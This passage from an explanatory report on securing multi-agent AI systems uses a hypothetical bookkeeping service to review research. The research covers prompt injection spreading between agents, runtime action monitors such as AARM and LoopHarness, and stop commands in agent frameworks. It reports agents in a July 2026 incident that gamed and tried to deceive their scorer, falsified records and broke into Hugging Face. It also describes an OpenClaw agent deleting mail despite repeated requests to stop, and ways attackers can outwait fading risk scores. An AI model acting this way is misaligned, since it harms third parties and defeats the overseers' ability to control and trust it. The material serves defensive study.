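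Other experiments gave the text an easier path through stores that agents search or share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes earlier work on an "AI Worm" that spread between e-mail assistants. The assistants' software automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved it when they wrote new messages, so the text spread without any assistant choosing to save it. Another study, MURMUR, poisoned the stored state of a single agent shared by several users. Because they all used the same store, the text didn't need to copy itself. In a test of spread through social posts by coding agents, however, the text never got past the first hand-off.

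### Errors that spread without copying themselves

In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary mistakes spread between agents. They built 900 tasks in software and data engineering and tested groups of agents running on four small models. In one set of tasks, they gave a single agent a false fact and counted how many later responses by other agents endorsed it or relied on it. The share ranged from 17.7% with GPT 4.1 mini to 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, and more plausible falsehoods spread further.

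These percentages aren't values of *p*, because one agent may give several responses and may encounter the false fact more than once. A language model judged whether each response was influenced, and judges of this kind agreed with human annotators in 84–89% of cases.

Agents can also lose a correct warning as they pass it along. Mazumder and colleagues gave each group of agents a marked piece of information and recorded how far it travelled. How the agents were connected explained 7% to 40% of the variation, comparable to the effect of model choice. Losses were greatest where several branches met at one agent. If the branches disagreed, that agent tended to drop a requirement that came from only one branch, and still produced a complete and plausible answer.

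In the bookkeeping service, the research agent might pass on the owner's instruction to telephone before paying any new account, while another agent supplies the amount and due date. An orchestrator that combines the two reports could leave out the instruction, and the payment order would still look complete and pass a format check. A straight chain of agents avoids this loss, but it would presumably pass on a false account number as reliably as the instruction. The firm would do better to store the instruction as a rule in the gate, so that it applies even if an agent fails to repeat it.

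### One model call for several agents

Some systems save effort by asking a model to choose every agent's next action in a single call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested whether this lets an attack on one agent affect another. In a simulated kitchen, two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. The researchers added a false notice to Alice's observations, telling the reader to break two objects, and left Bob's unchanged. They compared a shared call with a separate call for each robot. The table gives the number of runs in which Bob did something harmful.

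| Robots that received the notice | Shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With only five runs per condition, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 against 0 about one time in six, even if the type of call made no difference. An earlier phase also ran the shared condition with the notice given to Alice alone, and Bob misbehaved in all five runs. Combining the phases gives 8 of 10 against 0 of 5, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The benefit is probably real, but five clean runs can't establish that the true rate is zero. All the runs used one kitchen and GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

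Separate calls protected Bob but not Alice. Alice attempted an average of 4.4 harmful actions per run, up from 0.8, because the model could no longer give the job to Bob. The share of harmful goals the team achieved fell from 90% to 50%.

The robots still shared a memory. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote a more elaborate notice that presented the harmful action as part of Bob's own task. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four, but Bob acted on it in only one, after finishing the assigned work. Ending the session as soon as the task was complete would have prevented that action. Giving each robot its own memory would stop notices from spreading this way at all, but the robots would then lose useful information about the kitchen.

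When only Bob received the notice, Alice was never affected. The researchers attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model chose Alice's action before it reached Bob's text. That is hard to reconcile with a single call, in which the model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action. The model may instead tend to give extra jobs to the robot listed later, since Bob carried out 7.2 harmful actions per run and Alice 2.4 when both received the notice. The researchers' advice to list agents with untrusted input last therefore needs more evidence.

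The shared call also makes a failure harder to trace. A monitor that checked only actions would trace the failure to Bob, whose input was clean, and miss the notice in Alice's input. In 13 of the 30 attacked runs in the study's main multi-robot phase, the team achieved a harmful goal and still finished its assigned task, so checking only whether the task was finished would have missed the attack.

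### A person who carries every message

A stricter design removes all automatic traffic between agents. Each agent works in an isolated session, and a person reads every output before copying it into the next one. This cuts off shared memory, shared prompts and direct requests, so a failure can spread only in output that the person lets through.

Shigemura (2025), in *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems*, ran 47 trials in which ChatGPT drafted an answer, Gemini checked its logic, and Copilot audited its transparency and safety. A human supervisor passed the text between them until the answer stopped changing. About 89% of the trials reached a stable answer, after 12.3 rounds on average. With three transfers per round, the supervisor passed along roughly 37 messages for each answer.

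The trials provide little evidence that the design is secure. One supervisor carried the messages and scored the results. The trials did not include a comparison with the same agents exchanging messages automatically, so nobody can tell how much the supervisor contributed. The models were public versions that their owners could change during the month of testing. The paper describes the roles both as three companies' models and as three ChatGPT sessions, so it is unclear how independent the checks were.

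Agents can settle on a wrong answer; for example, three agents could all agree that the mill's account ends in 77 and all be wrong. Shigemura supports the claim of stability with a theorem about processes that bring any two starting points closer together at every step. But the paper defines the auditing step as having this property and never measures whether it does.

People who carry messages between agents are good at noticing one that is out of place, such as a request for a password. They are much less likely to notice a false account number in an ordinary supplier list. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, simulated users passed every infected document from one assistant to the next without inspecting it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many infections careful readers would stop, but it shows that passing documents by hand without inspecting them doesn't stop the spread. For the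 bookkeeping firm, carrying messages by hand might make sense for a few changes of supplier details each week, but it couldn't handle the service's ordinary traffic.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There are two detailed accounts, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

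OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software in a closed environment. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated workspace. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards".

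Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal service that all the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned work to one another and maintained common tools. One agent with a large remaining budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached goals that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably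 couldn't have.

The agents also spread among themselves the mistaken belief that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They had found a way to produce the answers their tasks required, but hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

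The agents used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and any that one agent found became available to all the others through the message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway to help the group. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, apparently because of an outside process. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

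Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found the message board but decided that the test could continue. In early July, the company shut down the compromised service after an outage, replaced it and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the response still did not understand how important the messages were.

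The outside investigation also has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and an enormous quantity of records to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators sometimes caught only later. Stored messages and OpenAI's separate account support the report's broad outline well, but claims about why particular agents acted as they did are less certain.

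### Isolation and group tests after the incident

Each agent had its own workspace, but all of them used the same internal service. OpenAI had also given them a shared login to it, so the notes in May didn't require a security flaw. A list of everything the agents could all write to would have revealed this connection, even though their separate workspaces suggested they were isolated. The bookkeeping firm should make such a list for its own service, including logs, caches and download servers that people rarely think of as ways to communicate.

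The spread model's assumption of a fixed number of contacts also fails for the message board, because any agent that found the board could read everything on it. During the main period of the attack, 533 agents were active there and over 90% of them joined in. If a filter had blocked 60% of those recruitments, a single post could still have drawn in about 190 agents (533 × 0.9 × 0.4). The effective remedy is to remove a shared board, because even with a good filter, too many of its readers would still be recruited.

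The replacement on 6 July erased the old board's messages, but agents had built a new board two days later. OpenAI points out that the research model responsible for most of the activity had trained while the earlier board existed. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that such behaviour became more common during one training run. The model may therefore have retained a habit it learned from using the earlier board, which clearing a shared store would not remove.

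The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way with normal safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its product instructions and harness could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it had learned what to look for. A low rate per agent is also less reassuring in a large group, because a single agent was enough to start the message board. By simple proportion, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 7 of the 700 participants.

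Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed any of this, because the agents needed other agents to find, a shared place to write, and enough time to organise. A useful group test would run many agents together for days, with the same shared services as the real system and some tasks that can't be completed. Testers would count messages between agents that should not be communicating, and would agree beforehand to stop the run if any appeared. OpenAI had such evidence in June but had no rule requiring it to act on it.

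People could probably have recognised the problem from the messages, since the agents wrote to one another fairly openly, not in the disguised form that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues anticipate. The difficulty was the number of messages. At one a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need about 146 working days to read 70,000. An automatic alarm triggered by any such messages would have been more useful than a careful reader.

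The records need protection too, and here the two reports differ. OpenAI states that none of the agents' observed attempts to alter their records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified the record of some commands or results. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, but they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, so that the failure of one doesn't disable the others. For the bookkeeping service, that means keeping the gate's log on a system that no agent can reach and comparing it with the bank's own list of payments.

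## Checking actions over a long run

A gate that checks only where an account number came from would let the payments agent pay the mill's bill forty times, because the number is genuine every time. To catch the repetition, the gate must compare each payment with the owner's request and with what the agents have already done. A runtime action monitor is a component that makes these comparisons while the agents work.

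### The five decisions in AARM

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies requirements for a monitor of this kind but reports no tests of a working system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is now developing AARM as an open specification that any vendor can use.

The monitor intercepts every tool call before it runs. It evaluates the call using the user's original request, the permissions behind the call, the earlier actions in the session, and the sensitivity of any data the agent has read. It then makes one of five decisions and saves a signed record.

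| Decision | Effect | Example in the bookkeeping service |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs unchanged | Paying a bill the owner asked the service to pay |
| Deny | The action does not run | Any transfer to a known fraudster's account |
| Modify | The action runs with changed details | Sending a report with the account numbers masked |
| Step up | The action waits for a person's approval | The first payment to a new supplier |
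| Defer | The action waits for more information | A payment while the supplier register is offline |

When the monitor defers an action, it waits for information that another program may be able to supply, whereas stepping up requires a person's authority. Errico requires the monitor to defer when a rule needs information that the session does not yet contain, or when equally ranked rules conflict. If the question is not resolved in time, the monitor refuses the action by default. Actions that depend on a deferred one must wait too. Once too many are waiting, the monitor refuses new ones to limit the queue's length.

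Earlier actions can lead the monitor to block something it would normally allow, or to allow something it would normally block. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send e-mail, but the monitor should stop it from e-mailing an outsider after it has read the records. Deleting records is normally forbidden, but the monitor may allow it if the user has just asked the agent to delete her own test data.

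Errico also recommends measuring how far an agent has drifted from its task:

$$D(r_0, a_n) = 1 - \cos(\text{embed}(r_0), \text{embed}(a_n))$$

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the original request, *a*<sub>n</sub> is the current action, and "embed" turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the two lists point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and *D* is 0. *D* could help detect an agent that starts by preparing for a customer meeting, follows a mention of a competitor's prices, and ends up reading confidential strategy documents, with a plausible reason for every step. It would do little to catch the forged invoice, because the payment still matches the owner's request.

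The firm must also choose where to put the monitor. A monitor on the network between the agents and their tools is hard to bypass, but it lacks the owner's original request unless the harness passes that on. One inside the agents' own software has the whole conversation but misses any tool call that takes another path. One in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it can detect only that a program has opened a connection, not that an agent is paying a bill. Errico therefore accepts operating-system monitors only as an extra layer alongside one of the others.

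### What the monitor needs on record

A monitor can check an action only against what someone has recorded. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed old agent logs through a rule-based monitor. The monitor caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs had no timestamps and rarely included approvals. Without a recorded approval, a monitor cannot determine whether the owner authorised a payment.

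The record of an approval should also include how often the agents have used it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when agents retry a step, delegate it or resume after a crash, they can use one approval several times. They recommend keeping the count outside the model's context, where a restart cannot erase it.

Researchers tested their own monitor on 240 simulated tasks, half of which had a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Fixed checks on a fuller record, which also covered memory writes, summaries, approvals and rollbacks, revealed 91.7% without flagging any harmless run. Most of these checks took less than 25 microseconds. The fuller record was designed to reveal the kinds of faults that were planted, so the monitor would probably miss more in a live service.

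A monitor that checks only proposed actions also misses the ones an agent fails to propose. If the payments agent skips the phone call to the owner, the monitor has no tool call to inspect. On one coding benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions, and existing models detected at most 49% of the problems. A rule in the gate can cover this case by refusing the transfer until there is a record of the phone call.

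### Where the Simplex analogy breaks down

The Simplex architecture switches to a trusted backup controller while the system can still recover. To copy it fully, the firm would need a description of every state from which its service can recover and a trusted fallback, but it is unlikely to have either.

A braking car's state is essentially its position and speed, while the bookkeeping service's state includes the agents' contexts, memory and files, the model server's cache, and everything the bank and suppliers have already received. Nobody can list which combinations are recoverable. Even restoring a saved state may not work completely. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests on seven families of freely downloadable models, in which the harness abandoned a line of work and removed it from the conversation, but the server kept cached results from that work. In 25 of 63 cases, these results changed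 a later decision they should not have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25, but a firm that rents its model from another company may have no way to inspect the cache.

The obvious fallback is to refuse the action, which is simple enough to verify but leaves work such as the wages transfer half-finished. A second language model could try to finish the job, but it would be as hard to verify as the first. A person could also take over, although Errico treats human approvers as only partly trusted because attackers can deceive or coerce them.

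Some of the design carries over, including the simple gate that the agents cannot alter. The firm can also hold outgoing messages and transfers in a queue until they pass a check, which according to Shah and Kathrotia has reduced irreversible mistakes. The closest thing to a backup mode may be to remove an agent's privileges step by step as suspicion grows, until it can only read. This prevents the agent from making new transfers, but also from fixing half-finished ones.

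### Risk that builds up across tasks

Simplex also assumes that the monitor needs to know only the system's present state. With agents, the danger may be a pattern spread over many tasks. Suppose the gate requires the owner's approval for payments above 1,000 euros, and the payments agent sends 900 euros to the same new account on each of five days. Each payment is below the limit, so a monitor that resets every day would miss the pattern. It would need to keep a running total to detect that 4,500 euros had gone to that account.

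AARM requires a monitor to gather context within a session but not across sessions. Wu and colleagues, who developed LoopHarness, write that every comparable defence they know of resets its risk record when a run ends. In each iteration, their agents pick up a job, do it and check the result.

If an attack has a chance *p* of getting past the safeguards in each iteration, and the iterations are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* iterations is

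$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For *p* = 0.05 and *N* = 14, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%. A defence that stops 95% of attacks on a single task would therefore be more likely than not to fail at least once over 14 tasks.

Independence is a strong assumption. A filter with fixed rules blocks the same malicious text every time, so repeating the attempt gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula suggests. Even without independence, the chance is at least 51% if each iteration carries at least a 5% risk whatever happened before it. Results from Wu and colleagues fit neither extreme. With only an ordinary single-task defence in place, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of runs with five iterations and 6.2% of runs with ten, close to the 5.7% that a constant risk would produce. The rate was still 6.2% with twenty iterations, where a constant risk would give 11.1%.

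They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on independence. Suppose an attacker spreads an attack over several tasks so well that everything the monitor receives during the whole run is just as likely to appear in harmless work. The monitor must then raise the alarm equally often in both cases. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have to stop 90% of the harmless runs, and a more capable model would do no better. Only additional evidence can help, such as a ledger showing that someone has already refused this job. Real attacks may not meet this strict condition, because the pieces can become visible when the agent recalls them together.

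### LoopHarness's risk score

LoopHarness keeps this additional evidence in a layer around the agent's ordinary harness. Each iteration goes through the following steps.

1. The harness verifies the stored memory and counters.
2. An intake check admits a limited number of jobs. It rejects any that exceed the permitted scope, claim a false origin, or repeat refused work without a new authorisation.
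3. The agent does each admitted job. After each one, a component called the governor checks whether the agent has used up its budget.
4. An arbiter compares the claimed result with the record of what the tools did, and may consult a language model.
5. The harness saves the result if the arbiter accepts it, and updates a risk score.
6. The governor continues or halts the run.

In slightly simplified notation, the risk score is

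$$X_i = \max(r_i,\ \gamma_i X_{i-1})$$

*X*<sub>i</sub> is the score after iteration *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the strongest evidence of an attack in that iteration. The factor γ<sub>i</sub> determines how much of the previous score remains. It starts at a fixed value between 0 and 1, so old evidence fades. Once the harness detects a clear breach of its rules, such as a forged origin or altered memory, γ<sub>i</sub> becomes 1 and stays there. The score is then latched, so it can rise but not fall.

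Suppose an iteration produces evidence of strength 0.9 and nothing suspicious happens afterwards. The factor is 0.8, and the harness blocks a risky payment while the score is at least 0.5.

| Quiet iterations | Fading score | Latched score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.900 |

With a fading score, the attacker only has to wait three iterations. In general, if the evidence has strength ρ and the limit is θ, the wait is

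$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(\rho/\theta)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Here ln 1.8 / ln 1.25 is 2.63, which gives three. The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so an attacker waits no longer in a run of ten thousand iterations than in a run of ten.

The latch requires a breach that fixed rules can establish. Strong evidence without such a breach still fades, so an attacker's best chance is to avoid breaking a rule, even if its actions look suspicious. Wu and colleagues accept this weakness to avoid punishing ordinary work. A large payment that the owner has authorised triggers a closer check, but neither the payment nor a checker's uncertainty raises the score. If they did, a busy month of legitimate bills could gradually lock the bakery out of its own account.

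### A bound on unauthorised actions

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let *U* be the number of unauthorised irreversible actions in a run. Its expected value satisfies

$$E[U] \le B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{d}$$

*B* is the number of suspicious irreversible actions that the governor counts before it halts the run. *m* is the largest number of irreversible actions that can take place in one iteration. *d* is the arbiter's minimum detection rate, the smallest chance that it catches an iteration containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules have accepted. The bound rests on three assumptions:

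- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, no iteration contains more than *m*, and the governor checks the budget after each job.
- Whatever has happened before, the arbiter catches such an iteration with probability at least *d*, which is greater than zero, and the run then halts.
- The governor's counter never goes down, even after a restart or a memory rollback.

The two parts of the bound cover different actions. The governor counts actions that break the fixed rules. The count can be at most *B* − 1 at the last check before the halt, and at most *m* more actions can follow, which gives *B* + *m* − 1. This part needs no language model. Only the arbiter can catch unauthorised actions that satisfy all the rules. It needs at most 1/*d* attempts on average, and each attempt may let through *m* actions, which gives *m*/*d*.

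Suppose the bookkeeping service admits two jobs per iteration, each with at most one payment, so *m* = 2. The firm sets *B* = 3, and the arbiter catches at least half of the iterations it should, so *d* = 0.5. The bound is 3 + 2 − 1 + 2/0.5 = 8 payments. The bound would be the same if the service ran for a year, but it would rise to 44 if *d* were only 0.05.

The bound applies to the average, so a particular run can exceed it. With *d* = 0.5, the chance that eight or more payments get past the arbiter is at most 12.5%. The bound also counts payments regardless of size, and one large transfer may be enough to empty the bakery's account.

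The assumption about *d* is the weakest because nobody has measured *d*. Wu and colleagues tried 18 variations of an attack designed with full information about the defence. Against the hardest, the system countered about 51% of attempts. They say this figure is not an estimate of *d* because it covers all attempts, not only those that satisfy the fixed rules. The forged invoice may satisfy all the rules, and an arbiter without a second source for the account number might almost never object. As *d* approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

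### How LoopHarness performed

Wu and colleagues built their main test from 200 harmless tasks in Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated environments with working tools. Each run had ten tasks, one per iteration. They ran five kinds of attack 200 times each, with a matching harmless run for comparison. In each attack, the agent did a normal task in circumstances that should have ruled it out, for example because someone had refused the task earlier. The attacks contained no suspicious text.

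The attacks succeeded in 0.1% of runs with LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% under the simpler defences. In harmless runs, the agents still completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness, slightly below the 97.4% they completed with no defence.

The high starting rates are less alarming than they look because an attack counted as successful if the agent completed a normal task that it should have refused. Without the necessary records, the attack success rate was bound to be close to the ordinary completion rate. Each kind of attack also targeted one component of LoopHarness. The table shows the effect of removing that component, with success rates in percent.

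| Attack | Component removed | Full system | Without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused task returns with an old authorisation | Intake check | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Someone alters stored memory after a crash | Memory guard | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| The claimed result contradicts the tool records | Arbiter | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| A risky task arrives after a quiet period | Risk score | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| A finished task arrives again | Governor | 0.5 | 97.0 |

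No component could replace another. Removing the governor also let through 97% of the attacks that waited for a quiet period, because nothing then acted on a high risk score. Wu and colleagues had not predicted this result.

A separate test of the latch used evidence of strength 0.8, a decay factor of 0.7 and a limit of 0.5. With a fading score, no attack succeeded after one quiet iteration, but 97% did after two, as the formula predicts. With the latch, no attack succeeded after one, two or four quiet iterations.

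The caveat about the memory guard applies to all five components, because every attack broke a rule that one of them enforces. A second set of attacks, which used hidden instructions to try to send out secret data, is more informative about the benefit over existing defences. The researchers ran these attacks on tasks they had set aside while tuning the system. LoopHarness reduced the attack success rate in runs of ten iterations from 6.2% to zero. All these results come from one choice of models and one run of each experiment, so they don't show how much the figures would vary.

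### False halts and deliberate ones

LoopHarness caused no false halts in 97 harmless runs of ten tasks, but a true rate of about 3% could still produce that result. At that rate, a firm making 40 such runs a day would have about one false halt daily. The simulated tasks were also tidier than those in a real inbox, where a supplier may send the same invoice twice or an owner may change her mind about a payment she has refused.

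Attackers can also exploit a latched score to stop legitimate work. In one test where the attacker aimed only to trigger the latch, no run completed all its tasks afterwards. Someone who can't steal the bakery's money might still be able to block its payments. LoopHarness as tested has no authorised procedure for clearing the score. Wu and colleagues recommend adding one that requires authentication and applies only to a specific scope, and they warn that halting is useful only if someone is available to respond. The bookkeeping firm should at least keep a separate score for each customer, so that a malicious e-mail to the florist can't halt the bakery's payments.

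### Budgets for runaway loops

An agent can also do damage by repeating legitimate work. The budget *B* doesn't prevent this, because it counts only actions that break the rules or come with evidence of an attack. If it counted every payment, an agent that spent a long day paying approved bills would look like one stuck in a runaway loop.

LoopHarness uses other limits for repetition. The firm can limit how many times the agent completes a particular job, which would stop it from paying the same flour bill twice. The governor also caps the number of calls to its more expensive checking model. It halts the run after a set number of irreversible actions without progress, but only if the risk score has reached at least half the level that would halt the run by itself. An agent that sends the mill a polite reminder every minute could stay below that halfway point, so the firm would also need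 simple daily caps, such as on the number of messages and the total paid.

Budgets must also cover the whole group. With *B* = 3 and *m* = 2, each session can make at most four payments that break the rules, but forty sessions with separate counters can make up to 160. An orchestrator could also start a new session whenever an old one used up its budget, unless the new session inherited the count. Wu and colleagues leave groups of agents to future work. Errico's summary of version 1.0, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), requires compliant systems to address attacks that spread between agents but postpones the requirements for coordinating agents to version 2.

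### Checkers that share the agent's errors

Suppose forged documents deceive the agent 10% of the time and a checker 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail in 1% of cases. If the checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent, both fail in 10% of cases, and the check adds nothing. LoopHarness therefore requires its more demanding checks to use a different model from the agent's.

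Wu and colleagues tested the alternative by giving the checker the same model as the agent. Attack success in the main test stayed at 0.1%, because the fixed rules caught those attacks without needing the checker's judgement. But the agents completed only 92.9% of the target tasks in harmless runs, down from 96.9%, almost entirely because the checker's false alarms halted runs early. Across the 18 variations designed to evade the defence, the lowest rate of countered attempts fell from about 51% to 39%. None of those attacks succeeded, but the fall suggests that a shared model weakens the part of the defence that depends on the checker's judgement.

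Using a checker model from another company may not be enough, because both models may have only the forged invoice as evidence. The checker also needs a source that the forger did not write, such as the supplier register.

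## What pause, reject, cancel and time-out commands guarantee

A risk score or a budget can halt agents automatically, but sometimes a person notices the problem first. If she types "stop" into a chat, the message may just be added to the model's context, in which case the agent stops only if the model follows it. When software enforces the command, the harness ends the run or blocks its tool calls regardless of what the model outputs next.

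### The OpenClaw e-mail case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and direct by chat message. She explained what happened in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, along with a description of her screenshot.

Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context, so the software condensed the conversation to make room. According to Yue, the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent then started deleting her mail.

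At 6:01 p.m. Yue typed "Do not do that". A minute later she typed "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and killed the agent's processes, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* describes.

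Yue herself concluded that the agent had lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but acknowledged that she might have missed something. In either case, her instruction to wait and her requests to stop were only text for the model to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is also only text, and a later session may not contain it.

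OpenClaw's release notes (2026), published within days, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that abort a run. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* covers all three of Yue's messages, but a phrase works only if it is the whole message. By default, the software passes a message that isn't on the list, such as "Stop deleting my e-mail", to the model at the model's next turn, so a command that is already running may finish first.

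Some gaps remained in the software stop too. The user has to ask the agent to end any program it has started in the background, which brings back the original problem. In June, the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for a stop command that had no effect while OpenClaw was running a long command to condense a conversation.

### Four conditions for a reliable stop

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies ready-made parts of the harness, including functions for approval, cancellation and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July, tested whether these functions do what their names suggest. He sets four conditions:

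1. While a run is paused for approval, no action that is supposed to wait for the decision takes effect.
2. An action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, it doesn't repeat an action that has already taken effect.
4. After the caller (the person or program that started the run) learns that it has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

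An action takes effect when the agent's tool can no longer undo it by itself, for example when the bank accepts a transfer. Preparing the transfer doesn't count. The four conditions set no deadline for a decision, so a run that waits forever satisfies them all.

No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers the conditions from the functions' names, the documentation and advice to developers. The documentation of LangGraph, one of the frameworks he tested, describes pausing "graph execution", which most readers would take to mean the whole workflow. He therefore describes a failure as a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug. This caution is reasonable because LangGraph's documentation also warns that an interrupted step restarts from its beginning.

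### A refund waits while a payment goes out

Suppose a customer of the bakery appears to cancel a wedding cake. The orchestrator plans two actions, refunding the customer 500 euros and paying the freelance decorator a cancellation fee of 200 euros. The bakery has put an approval pause before the refund and expects the pause to delay the fee as well.

1. The framework starts both branches in the same step, because neither needs the other's result.
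2. The refund branch reaches the approval pause and stops.
3. The payment branch continues, and the bank accepts the transfer of 200 euros.
4. The framework reports that the run is paused, and the owner sees a request to approve the refund.
5. She rings the customer, learns that the cancellation was a mistake, and rejects the refund.

The owner's rejection stops the refund, but the decorator already has the 200 euros. Both actions came from the same mistaken plan. Khan calls this a sibling leak because the two branches are siblings in the same step.

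A quicker answer wouldn't have helped, since the payment was complete before the owner received the question. In one of Khan's tests, the parallel branch sent a real web request to a local server, which received it 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. When he varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, the parallel action took effect during the pause in all 20 runs at every length.

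Khan argues that a framework of this kind has three options when a step contains an approval pause. It can make the other branches wait before they change anything outside the system, which gives up some of the speed of parallel work. It can let them act, which causes the leak. Or it can send each action to a separate component that tracks what people have decided. Developers could build this component into their own framework, but an outside one can serve several frameworks without waiting for each to change.

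### Results for six frameworks

Khan wrote small test programs that contain no language model, so random variation in a model's answers couldn't affect the results. He decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and every verdict was the same in at least three computing environments. Five of the six frameworks have an approval gate before an action runs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no such gate to test.

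| Framework | Holds parallel actions during a pause | Avoids repeating actions on resume | Prevents actions after cancellation | Prevents actions after a reported time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | No | No | Only for interruptible tools | No |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | No | No | No | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Yes | No, for tools in a worker thread | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Yes | Only for interruptible tools | No |
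| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes | Only for interruptible tools | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | No, for tools in a worker thread | Yes, but it reports too late |

All five frameworks with an approval gate leaked, so a rejection could come too late in any of them. They represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. The four designs handle parallel work in quite different ways, so a single team's programming error is unlikely to explain the leaks.

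When a LangGraph run resumes, the interrupted part of the workflow restarts from its beginning. If that part pays a deposit and then asks the owner to approve the balance, it pays the deposit again once she approves. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

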